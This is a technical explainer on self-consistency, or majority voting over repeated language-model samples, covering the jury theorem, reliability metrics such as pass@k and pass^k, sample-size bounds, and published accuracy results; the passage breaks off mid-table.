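# Self-consistency and majority voting: sampling a language model repeatedly to pool its answers and judge its reliability

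## What is majority voting over repeated answers?

Majority voting over repeated answers means asking a language model the same question several times and returning the answer that comes up most often. Researchers mostly call the method self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced that name in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), where they found that the method was more accurate than a single answer on a range of arithmetic and commonsense tests. People use the vote to choose an answer when the model's attempts disagree, and they use the winning answer's share of the votes to judge how reliable that answer is.

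### Why a model's answers vary

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $u_i$, its probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose the scores of two candidate tokens differ by 1. At $T = 1$ the higher-scoring token is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. At $T = 0.5$ it is 7.4 times as likely, and at $T = 2$ only 1.6 times. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, often after cutting off the unlikeliest candidates. Each token becomes part of the text that determines the probabilities of the next one, so a different word early on can send the rest of the answer down another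 route.

As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token wins every time, which is greedy decoding. In theory greedy decoding gives the same text on every run. In practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from an AI lab, describes 1,000 runs of one prompt ("Tell me about Richard Feynman") at temperature zero on a large Qwen model. The runs produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The main cause is that a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers up. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different score, enough to tip a near-tie between two tokens. When the lab rewrote the operations so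 that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out identical. (Identical texts can of course all contain the same mistake.)

### Chains of thought and final answers

Self-consistency builds on an older technique, chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Asked how many cars are in a parking lot that held 3 before 2 more arrived, the model writes that there were 3 cars, that 2 more arrived, and that 3 + 2 = 5, then gives the answer 5. People usually elicit these steps by putting a few worked examples before the question. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" also works, though the model may then reason at length without reaching a clear conclusion. When that happens, a second prompt can include the reasoning and ask for the answer, as Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe in *Foundations of Large Language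 Models*.

Two chains of thought almost never match word for word, so a vote has to compare only the final answers, which a small program called a parser extracts. For arithmetic questions, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is", and for commonsense questions they took the whole string after those words. The parser also has to recognize the same answer in different notations. In an example from Xiao and Zhu, three samples give the chance of exactly one head in three coin flips. One lists the outcomes and gets 3/8, another applies the binomial formula and gets 0.375, and the third reasons badly and gets 1/3. The answer 3/8 should win two to one, but a program that compares raw strings would count three different answers with one vote each.

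### The procedure

With those pieces in place, the method of Wang and colleagues has five steps:

1. Write a prompt that elicits a chain of thought, and add the question.
2. Draw $m$ samples from the model, each a complete answer with its own reasoning, at a temperature above zero.
3. Extract the final answer from each sample and set the reasoning aside.
4. Count how often each answer occurs.
5. Return the most frequent one.

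In the main experiments, $m$ was 40 and the temperature was 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical temperature range. The samples don't depend on one another, so they can all run at once, but the total computation grows in proportion to $m$. The method requires no training or data labeling. Ensembles, a much older idea in machine learning, pool the outputs of several separately trained models. Wang and colleagues call their method a "self-ensemble" because all the votes come from a single model.

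If $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the extracted answers, the returned answer is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 when sample $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for $a$, and "arg max" picks the answer with the most votes. The formula requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for a number or a multiple-choice letter and harder for free text.

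Wang and colleagues describe the count as "marginalizing out" the reasoning paths. In probability theory, to marginalize over something is to add up over all the forms it could take, so that it drops out of the result. Here the thing that drops out is the reasoning. Write $r$ for a reasoning path and $x$ for the question. The total probability that the model ends on answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid x)$$

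Suppose a model's most likely single path has probability 0.10 and ends in 26, while five other paths have probability 0.06 each and all end in 18. Picking the most likely path gives 26, but adding up the probabilities for each answer gives 18, with a total of at least 0.30. Real models have far too many possible paths to list, but each path appears among the samples about as often as its probability implies, so the share of samples that end in 18 estimates the total probability of 18. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) also treats the vote as a Monte Carlo estimate (one made by repeated random draws) of the model's distribution over answers. With enough samples, the vote therefore settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not that answer is correct.

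### The original hypothesis

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different ones, which would make the most common answer a good choice. In one of their examples, the model must find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of the samples reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

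This is only a tendency. On a yes-or-no question, for example, every sample that reaches a wrong answer reaches the same one, so mistakes can't scatter across different answers. Flawed reasoning can also lead to a correct answer. When asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the US, the model correctly answered no in one sample, but it relied on population figures that Wang and colleagues call "not exactly correct". That sample's vote counts as much as one with accurate figures.

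### A worked example

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she earn per day? The vote counts here are invented. Out of ten samples, six give the correct answer, $18 (nine eggs at $2). Three give $26 because they leave out the eggs used for baking, and one gives $14 because it multiplies the seven eggs she used by $2. The vote returns $18, and the agreement rate, the share of samples that give the most frequent answer, is 0.6.

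Six out of ten is a majority. If 18 had received only four votes and two other answers had received three each, the vote would still have returned 18, with an agreement rate of 0.4. That would strictly be a plurality vote, but the rule is usually called "majority vote" in both cases.

The formula doesn't include a rule for breaking ties. A program can choose at random among the tied answers, take whichever appeared first, draw another sample, or decline to answer. An odd number of samples prevents ties when there are only two possible answers, but with more possible answers, five samples can still split 2–2–1. With two samples and random tie-breaking, the result is exactly as likely to be right as a single sample, so voting can change accuracy only with three or more samples.

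Some samples yield no answer, for example because the text hit its length limit first. If that had happened to the sample whose answer was 14, the agreement rate would depend on how the program handled the blank. Dropping it would give 6 out of 9, or 0.67, while keeping it in the total would leave the rate at 6 out of 10, or 0.6. The winner is the same either way, but two studies that treat blanks differently would report different agreement rates. Evaluators who score each attempt as a success or failure face the same choice, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of AI agents on business workflows, counts decoding failures and system errors as failed attempts.

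### What to measure

The agreement rate doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The other common measures do, and each is an average over all the questions in a test:

- Single-sample accuracy, or pass@1, is the probability that one sample is correct.
- Voted accuracy, also written maj@k or cons@k, is the share of questions on which the vote over $k$ samples is correct.
- Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of questions on which at least one of $k$ samples is correct.
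- Pass^k is the probability that all $k$ samples are correct.

High coverage is of practical use only if something can recognize the right answer among the $k$, such as a set of tests for a piece of code. The vote picks its answer without any such check. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where an agent has to succeed every time. From $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, they estimate the last two measures for one question as

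$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ items out of $n$. In the egg example there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten samples. Four of those trios contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 116/120. Twenty contain only right answers, so pass^3 is 20/120. Voted accuracy works the same way: 18 appears at least twice in 80 of the trios, and another 18 trios contain three different answers, of which random tie-breaking gets a third right. That makes 86/120.

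The table shows these figures beside those for a different question with the same vote counts, where 26 is the right answer.

| Measure | 18 is correct | 26 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Single-sample accuracy | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Voted accuracy, 3 samples | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Voted accuracy, all 10 samples | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage, 3 samples | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Pass^3 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

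The agreement rate equals single-sample accuracy in the first column only because the winning answer is the right one.

These are estimates from only ten samples, so they can differ from the true probabilities. For $k = 5$, the coverage formula gives exactly 1 in the first column because only four of the ten samples are wrong, so any five must include a correct one. But if the true chance of a correct sample is 0.6, five fresh samples will all be wrong about 1% of the time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same distinction between subsets of the runs already observed and future independent attempts.

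If the samples on a question are independent and each has the same chance $p$ of being correct, pass^k equals $p^k$, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes. For example, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time. This shortcut works for one question at a time but can be badly wrong when applied to the average success rate on a whole test. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single try. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives 2%, but the measured pass^8 was around 25%. This is probably because the agent completes some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, and the reliable ones raise the average pass^8.

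### Other meanings of "consistency"

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on consistency and finds no commonly agreed definition of the term. Two of its other meanings are easy to confuse with agreement among repeated samples.

One sense of consistency is giving the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. A model could answer 18 in all ten samples on the egg problem, then 26 in all ten after someone rephrased it. The agreement rate would be 100% both times, but the model would still be inconsistent in this sense.

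The other is freedom from contradiction. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?". Newer models still have similar trouble. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 was 86% consistent on propositional logic but only 50% consistent on questions with nested negations. Drawing more samples of one question can't reveal either problem, because every sample responds to the same wording.

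## When is the most frequent answer the correct one?

A very large vote settles on the model's most likely answer, so it is correct only when that answer is correct. A vote of three or five samples also depends on luck, because a less likely answer can easily win a small vote. The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the simplest case of the mathematics behind such votes, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785.

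### Two possible answers

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, such as yes and no, and each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. A vote over three samples is correct if all three are correct or exactly two are, which has probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$. At $p = 0.6$ that is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, a little better than a single sample. For any odd number of samples $k$, the probability that the vote is correct is

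$$F_k(p) = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

| Samples | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 |

Condorcet's theorem covers the middle column. If $p$ is above one half, the probability of a correct majority rises with every two voters added and approaches 1. The climb can be slow, though. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated that 101 voters with $p = 0.6$ reach 0.979, while 1,001 voters with $p = 0.51$ only reach 0.737. Below one half the theorem runs in reverse, and more votes make the result worse. (Even numbers add nothing here. With random tie-breaking, four samples do exactly as well as three.)

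The turning point at one half comes out of a short calculation. Going from one sample to three changes the result only if the two new samples agree with each other and outvote the first. They turn a wrong result into a right one with probability $(1-p)p^2$, and a right one into a wrong one with probability $p(1-p)^2$. The net change is

$$F_3(p) - F_1(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

which is positive above one half and negative below it.

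The theorem assumes that the voters are independent and that each is more likely right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a tension between these premises. Real jurors hear the same witnesses, so their errors are correlated. One can restore independence by holding fixed everything the jurors share and considering one body of evidence at a time. But some bodies of evidence are misleading, and on those each juror is more likely wrong than right.

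Repeated samples from one model on one question are nearly independent, because the question, prompt and settings stay the same and only the random draws differ. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested this on a small Llama model that had answered the same 500 math problems in five separate sessions. A problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce, and they estimated the remaining correlation at about 0.0007. The competence premise, however, fails on some questions, because $p$ varies from question to question and is sometimes below one half.

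A model's average accuracy doesn't determine how accurate voting will be. A model could have a single-sample accuracy of 60% on three different yes-or-no tests and get a different result from voting on each. Let $p$ be the probability that a single sample answers a given question correctly. If $p$ is 0.6 on every question, a large enough vote gets everything right. If $p$ is 1 on 60% of the questions and 0 on the rest, the vote stays at 60% however many samples it uses. If $p$ is 0.8 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half, a large enough vote gets only 50%.

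### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, the correct one needs only a higher probability than any single rival, even if that is less than half. List and Goodin extended the jury theorem to plurality voting by proving that if each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option, the correct option is the most likely to win with any number of voters, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number grows. In one of their examples with five options, each voter picks the correct one with probability 0.35 and the strongest rival with probability 0.20. The correct option is the sole winner 51% of the time with 11 voters and 97% with 101.

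What matters, then, is how the wrong answers are distributed. Take two questions on which a model is right 40% of the time. On one, the remaining 60% splits evenly among three wrong answers. On the other, a single wrong answer takes 45%, and two more take 10% and 5%. With random tie-breaking, voted accuracy comes out as follows:

| Samples | Correct 0.40; wrong 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | Correct 0.40; wrong 0.45, 0.10, 0.05 |
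|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| 1,001 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The values in the right-hand column rise before they fall. A vote of three or five samples mostly eliminates the two rare errors, and the correct answer picks up part of their share. After that, only the correct answer, at 0.40, and the common error, at 0.45, are likely to win, and adding samples makes the error more likely to do so. A small vote can therefore help even on a question that a large vote is bound to get wrong. This can't happen with only two possible answers, since there are no rarer errors to eliminate.

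In an example from *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026), eight of 20 stored answers to a question are correct, and the vote uses nine of the 20 drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different. Gui and colleagues prove that, for a given number of correct answers, voting does worst when the wrong answers are all the same and best when they are all different. A log that records only whether each sample was right or wrong is therefore not enough to calculate voted accuracy. The result also refines the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues that mistakes tend to lead to different answers. The wrong answers don't all have to be different, but no single one may be more common than the correct one.

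Exact ties in probability are rare, but more samples cannot resolve them. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that if the correct answer is one of $r$ answers tied for most probable, its chance of winning a large vote approaches $1/r$.

### The margin and the number of samples

The margin is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. In the table above, it is +0.20 for the left-hand question and −0.05 for the right-hand one. With enough samples, the vote settles on the correct answer if the margin is positive and on the most likely wrong answer if it is negative. The further the margin is from zero, the fewer samples this takes.

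A standard argument gives a formula for this. Let $a^*$ be the model's most likely answer, and let $g$ be its probability minus that of the second most likely answer. When $a^*$ is correct, $g$ is the margin.

1. Pick one rival answer $b$. Score each sample +1 if it gives $a^*$, −1 if it gives $b$, and 0 if it gives anything else. The sum of the scores is the lead of $a^*$ over $b$ in the count.
2. The average score is at least $g$, so over $k$ samples the expected lead is at least $kg$. For $b$ to draw level or overtake, the sum has to fall short of its expected value by at least $kg$.
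3. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. For $k$ scores between −1 and 1, the probability of falling short by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-t^2/2k}$. Setting $t = kg$ gives $e^{-kg^2/2}$.
4. The vote can miss $a^*$ only if at least one rival catches up. If there are $A$ possible answers, there are $A - 1$ rivals, and the probability that any of them catches up is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

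The result is

$$P(\text{the vote misses } a^*) \;\le\; (A-1)\, e^{-kg^2/2}$$

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues prove the bound in this form in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026). *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used the same comparison with the runner-up to show that the vote converges. With two possible answers, $g$ is the distance between $p$ and $1-p$, and the bound becomes $e^{-2k(p-1/2)^2}$, the version in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

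The same argument applies when a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. The margin is then negative, say $-d$, and the vote can return the correct answer only if that answer appears in the samples at least as often as the likeliest wrong one. The probability of this is at most $e^{-kd^2/2}$, so voted accuracy on the question goes to zero as $k$ grows.

For a question with four possible answers and a margin of 0.2, the bound is $3e^{-0.02k}$:

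| Samples | Bound on the chance of missing the likeliest answer |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 200 | 0.055 |
| 300 | 0.007 |

At 40 samples, the number Wang and colleagues used, the bound is above 1, so it gives no information. It is a worst-case guarantee and usually very loose. For the question with shares of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, the bound at 100 samples is 41%, but the real chance of missing the correct answer is about 1%.

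The bound is more useful for showing how the required number of samples grows. To push it below some small probability $\delta$, one needs

$$k \ge \frac{2}{g^2}\,\ln\frac{A-1}{\delta}$$

With $\delta$ at 5% and four possible answers, a lead of 0.2 requires 205 samples and a lead of 0.1 requires 819. Halving the lead quadruples the number of samples required, because the expected lead in the count grows in proportion to $k$ while its random fluctuations grow only with the square root of $k$. The number of possible answers matters much less. With a hundred possible answers instead of four, a lead of 0.2 requires 380 samples.

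A better proof could improve the constants but not the dependence on the square of the lead, because *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) constructs questions on which the vote still fails with substantial probability when $k$ is below $1/g^2$. Bay and Yearick suggest a different guide to how many samples are worth drawing, the "effective number of answers", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. I would not rely on it when the lead is small.

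It is about 2 for two answers with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, but according to List and Goodin's figures, the most frequent answer among even 1,001 votes is correct only 74% of the time in such a case.

Because the bound shrinks exponentially, the most likely answer also keeps its lead once enough samples have been drawn. *Best-of-∞* (2025) proves that, for any probability below 1, there is a number of samples after which the leader never changes again with at least that probability.

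The samples show which answer leads and roughly by how much, but they don't reveal the sign of the margin, because someone has to know the correct answer to tell whether it is the one leading. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls plurality voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most frequent value.

### Why voted accuracy can rise and then fall

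A test contains some questions with positive margins and some with negative ones. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that this mixture can make voted accuracy rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. They ran GPT-3.5 on several multiple-choice tests and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. In one test, AVeriTeC, the model judged 500 factual claims by choosing among four verdicts. Voted accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples per claim increased from 2 to 1,000.

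Chen and colleagues call a question easy if a vote over infinitely many samples would get it right, and hard if such a vote would get it wrong. These labels depend only on how the model answers, regardless of how hard people find the question. On one easy claim in AVeriTeC, the model gave the correct verdict 67% of the time. On one hard claim, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a large vote is almost certain to be wrong.

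The effect is easy to reproduce with a test of yes-or-no questions in which half have $p = 0.8$ and the other half have $p = 0.4$.

| Samples | Questions with $p = 0.8$ | Questions with $p = 0.4$ | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.352 | 0.624 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.317 | 0.630 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.290 | 0.628 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.267 | 0.623 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

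With more samples, accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly but by at most 0.2 in total, while accuracy on the hard ones falls slowly but can drop by 0.4. Accuracy on the whole test peaks at five samples.

The formula for $F_3 - F_1$ gives the condition for the initial rise. Let $\alpha$ be the share of easy questions, $p_1$ the probability of a correct sample on those, and $p_2$ the probability on the hard ones. Three samples beat one if the gain on the easy questions exceeds the loss on the hard ones:

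$$\alpha\, p_1(1-p_1)(2p_1-1) \;>\; (1-\alpha)\, p_2(1-p_2)(1-2p_2)$$

In the example this is $0.096\,\alpha > 0.048\,(1-\alpha)$, so accuracy rises at first if more than a third of the questions are easy.

Later steps follow the same logic. Two extra samples can change the result only if the existing vote was decided by a single sample, and both new ones go against the winner. Writing $M = (k+1)/2$ for the smallest majority, the change is

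$$F_{k+2}(p) - F_k(p) = \binom{k}{M}\,[p(1-p)]^{M}\,(2p-1)$$

With the shorthand $v_1 = p_1(1-p_1)$ and $v_2 = p_2(1-p_2)$, the ratio of the gain on easy questions to the loss on hard ones is therefore

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2} \cdot \left(\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)^{M}$$

In the example this comes to $3 \times (2/3)^M$. The value is 2 going from one sample to three, 1.33 from three to five, and 0.89 from five to seven. Once it drops below 1, it stays below 1, so accuracy never recovers.

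A rise followed by a fall thus needs two things. There must be enough easy questions for the first step to help, and the ratio must shrink from one step to the next. It shrinks when $p_1 + p_2 > 1$, which means that the easy questions lie further from one half than the hard ones do. (The June 2024 version of the paper by Chen and colleagues states the condition on the share of easy questions the wrong way round. By that version, the test in the table would improve forever.)

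When $p_1 + p_2 < 1$, the hard questions settle first and the pattern reverses, so accuracy either rises throughout or falls and then rises. Chen and colleagues saw both in simulations with $p_1 = 0.85$ and $p_2 = 0.1$. Voted accuracy rose throughout with 60% easy questions, but fell before rising with 40%. By the inequality above, the threshold between the two patterns is about 45% easy questions.

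Setting the ratio equal to 1 also gives the best number of samples. In the example, the solution is $M = \ln 3 / \ln 1.5 \approx 2.7$, and the odd number nearest to $2M$ is five, which matches the table. Real tests have many different probabilities, not just two, so Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to a modest number of runs and used it to predict accuracy at other sample sizes. On AVeriTeC, the predictions closely matched the measured values. But fitting the curve requires questions with known answers, and the curve applies to new questions only if they have a similar mix of margins.

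*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Average accuracy fell beyond 15 samples per problem. On two problems, accuracy rose with more samples and then leveled off. On the third, the model gave the wrong answer 2 more often than the correct answer 4, and accuracy fell steadily as samples were added. The exact numbers mean little with only three problems and five trials of each, but the mechanism is the one in the formula.

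Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some questions falls. In the table, going from one sample to five raises accuracy on the test as a whole even though it lowers accuracy on half of the questions, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports a real case in which accuracy fell on most questions.

### The ceiling on voted accuracy

As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches 1 on each question with a positive margin and 0 on each question with a negative margin. Ignoring exact ties, average voted accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions whose most frequent answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

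Strictly speaking, the ceiling is a limit and not a maximum. In the test with $p = 0.8$ and $p = 0.4$, the limit is 0.5, and both a single sample and every vote in the table are more accurate than that. The word "ceiling" fits when voted accuracy approaches the limit from below, as Bay and Yearick saw in their data.

Coverage behaves differently because it needs only one correct sample, however many are wrong. If the samples are independent, coverage on a single question is $1 - (1-p)^k$, which never falls as $k$ grows. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The chance of at least one correct answer is 63% with 100 samples and above 99.99% with 1,000. The vote has practically no chance of being right in either case.

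Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this divergence by drawing 10,000 samples per problem. On 128 competition problems from MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried three ways of choosing a final answer: a plain majority vote, a separate model that scores each sample, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of the three was less than one percentage point, from 40.50% to 41.41%. As they point out, a correct answer that appears only rarely doesn't affect which answer is most common.

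Bay and Yearick reanalyzed some of these samples and others from a smaller model. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH-500 contains 500 problems from MATH.

| Model and test | Samples per problem | Single-sample accuracy | Voted accuracy at the plateau | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
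| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

On MATH-500, voted accuracy barely changed after about 64 samples. It was 43 percentage points below coverage, and this gap consists of problems that the model solved at least once but on which a wrong answer was more common. The vote still benefited from errors being scattered across different answers. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, yet the vote got 45% of all the problems right. So more than half of the problems the vote got right were ones the model usually got wrong.

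The gap is smaller with fewer samples and a stronger model. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each answered every MATH-500 problem nine times. For both models, the correct answer appeared but a wrong answer appeared more often on 6.6% of the problems. Rare correct answers have few chances to appear in nine samples, so these figures would probably grow with more sampling.

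High coverage can overstate a model's ability. On a four-option multiple-choice question, ten random guesses include the right option 94% of the time. Lucky guesses are less likely when the answer can be any number. Brown and colleagues checked this by reading 105 chains of thought that led to correct answers on GSM8K, and found that more than 90% were valid. Even on problems the model solved at most a tenth of the time, 11 of the 15 chains they read were valid, and three of the other four came from a problem whose official answer was wrong.

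So many of the rare correct answers come from real solutions, and a system that could recognize them would do much better than the vote. For some tasks such a system exists. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, Brown and colleagues let each project's own tests decide whether a fix worked. The share of bugs solved by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. (The tests weren't perfect: on 11.3% of the problems they gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same fix.)

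Without such a check, the only way to raise the ceiling is to change which answer is most frequent, by changing the prompt, the temperature or the model. Bay and Yearick predict that settings that make a model's answers more varied will raise the ceiling, and they describe an experiment to test this but leave it to later work. The outcome is uncertain because a higher temperature takes probability away from a dominant error on some questions and from a dominant correct answer on others.

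## How much accuracy does voting add?

Voting raised the accuracy of the best language models of 2022 by 18 percentage points on grade-school word problems. For later reasoning models, the effect ranges from a loss of a few points to a gain of ten or more. Much of the difference is due to how often a model's samples disagree, because voting has no effect when all the answers are the same.

### The 2022 experiments

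Wang and colleagues tested four models: UL2, LaMDA, PaLM and two versions of GPT-3. They drew 40 samples per question, repeated the experiment ten times and averaged the results. Their baseline was one greedy answer with a chain of thought. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Model | One greedy answer | Vote over 40 samples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
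| UL2-20B | 4.1 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6 | 23.4 | 8.8 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 | 27.7 | 10.6 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 | 74.4 | 17.9 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 17.9 |

Voting raised PaLM's accuracy less on commonsense questions, by between 1.1 and 6.3 points. It also helped on some tasks where chain-of-thought prompting lowers accuracy. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% when it answered directly, 81.0% with a single chain of thought, and 88.4% with a vote over many chains. Voting added little or nothing on other tasks. UL2 solved none of the puzzles that asked for the last letters of four words, with or without voting, and its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about coin flips went from 50.4% to 50.5%.

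The measured gain from voting depends on the baseline. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and averaged 19.7% with a single random sample. Voting scored 26.9%, a gain of 3.3 points over greedy decoding and 7.2 over a single sample.

Wang and colleagues also compared the vote with other ways of using the extra computation. One was beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step and extends them. As the number of beams grew from one to ten, UL2's accuracy on AQuA fell from 23.6% to 16.1%, while a vote over ten random samples reached 25.3%. Voting over the ten beams reached only 21.2%, probably because beams tend to be similar.

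Another alternative was to draw the same number of samples and return the one the model gave the highest probability. This helped GPT-3, but much less than voting did. But in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), where Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking answered competition math problems 80 times each, picking the answer with the highest average token log-probability lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 65.8%.

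The third alternative was to vary the prompt instead of the random draws. Wang and colleagues put the worked examples in LaMDA's prompt into 40 different orders, generated one greedy answer from each, and took the majority answer. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 random samples from a single prompt raised it to 27.7%. Voting over answers from three different sets of worked examples gave 18.6%.

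For everyday use, they suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, which they say give most of the gain. This held for UL2 on AQuA, where five samples gave 5.2 of the 7.2 points gained. But on MultiArith, another set of word problems, ten samples gave only about half of the gain from 40.

### Tests that models have nearly solved

In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) argues that newer models have made the method wasteful. Loo ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with up to 20 samples on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and on MATH-500. On HotpotQA, voting used about 20 times as many tokens and raised accuracy by 0.4 points. On MATH-500, accuracy peaked at around 10 samples and fell slightly beyond 15. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 98% on MATH-500 and reached 99.2% with three samples and 99.6% with 15.

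These results are weaker evidence against voting than they seem. Loo tested Flash-Lite on 250 questions, so a difference of 0.4 points is one question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 1.6 points amounts to four fifths of its remaining errors.

Loo blames the decline on stray wrong samples. That wouldn't explain a decline under a plain count of answers, because on a question the model usually gets right, more samples make the correct answer more likely to win. But Loo had a second model read all the samples and choose the most consistent answer, and that model may have done worse with more to read. The decline could also come from chance or from questions on which the most common answer is wrong.

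Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test, drew five samples per question and compared the vote's accuracy with the first sample's. The last two models in the table are small ones trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | First sample | Vote over 5 | Questions with five identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
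| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 97.8% | 94.9% |
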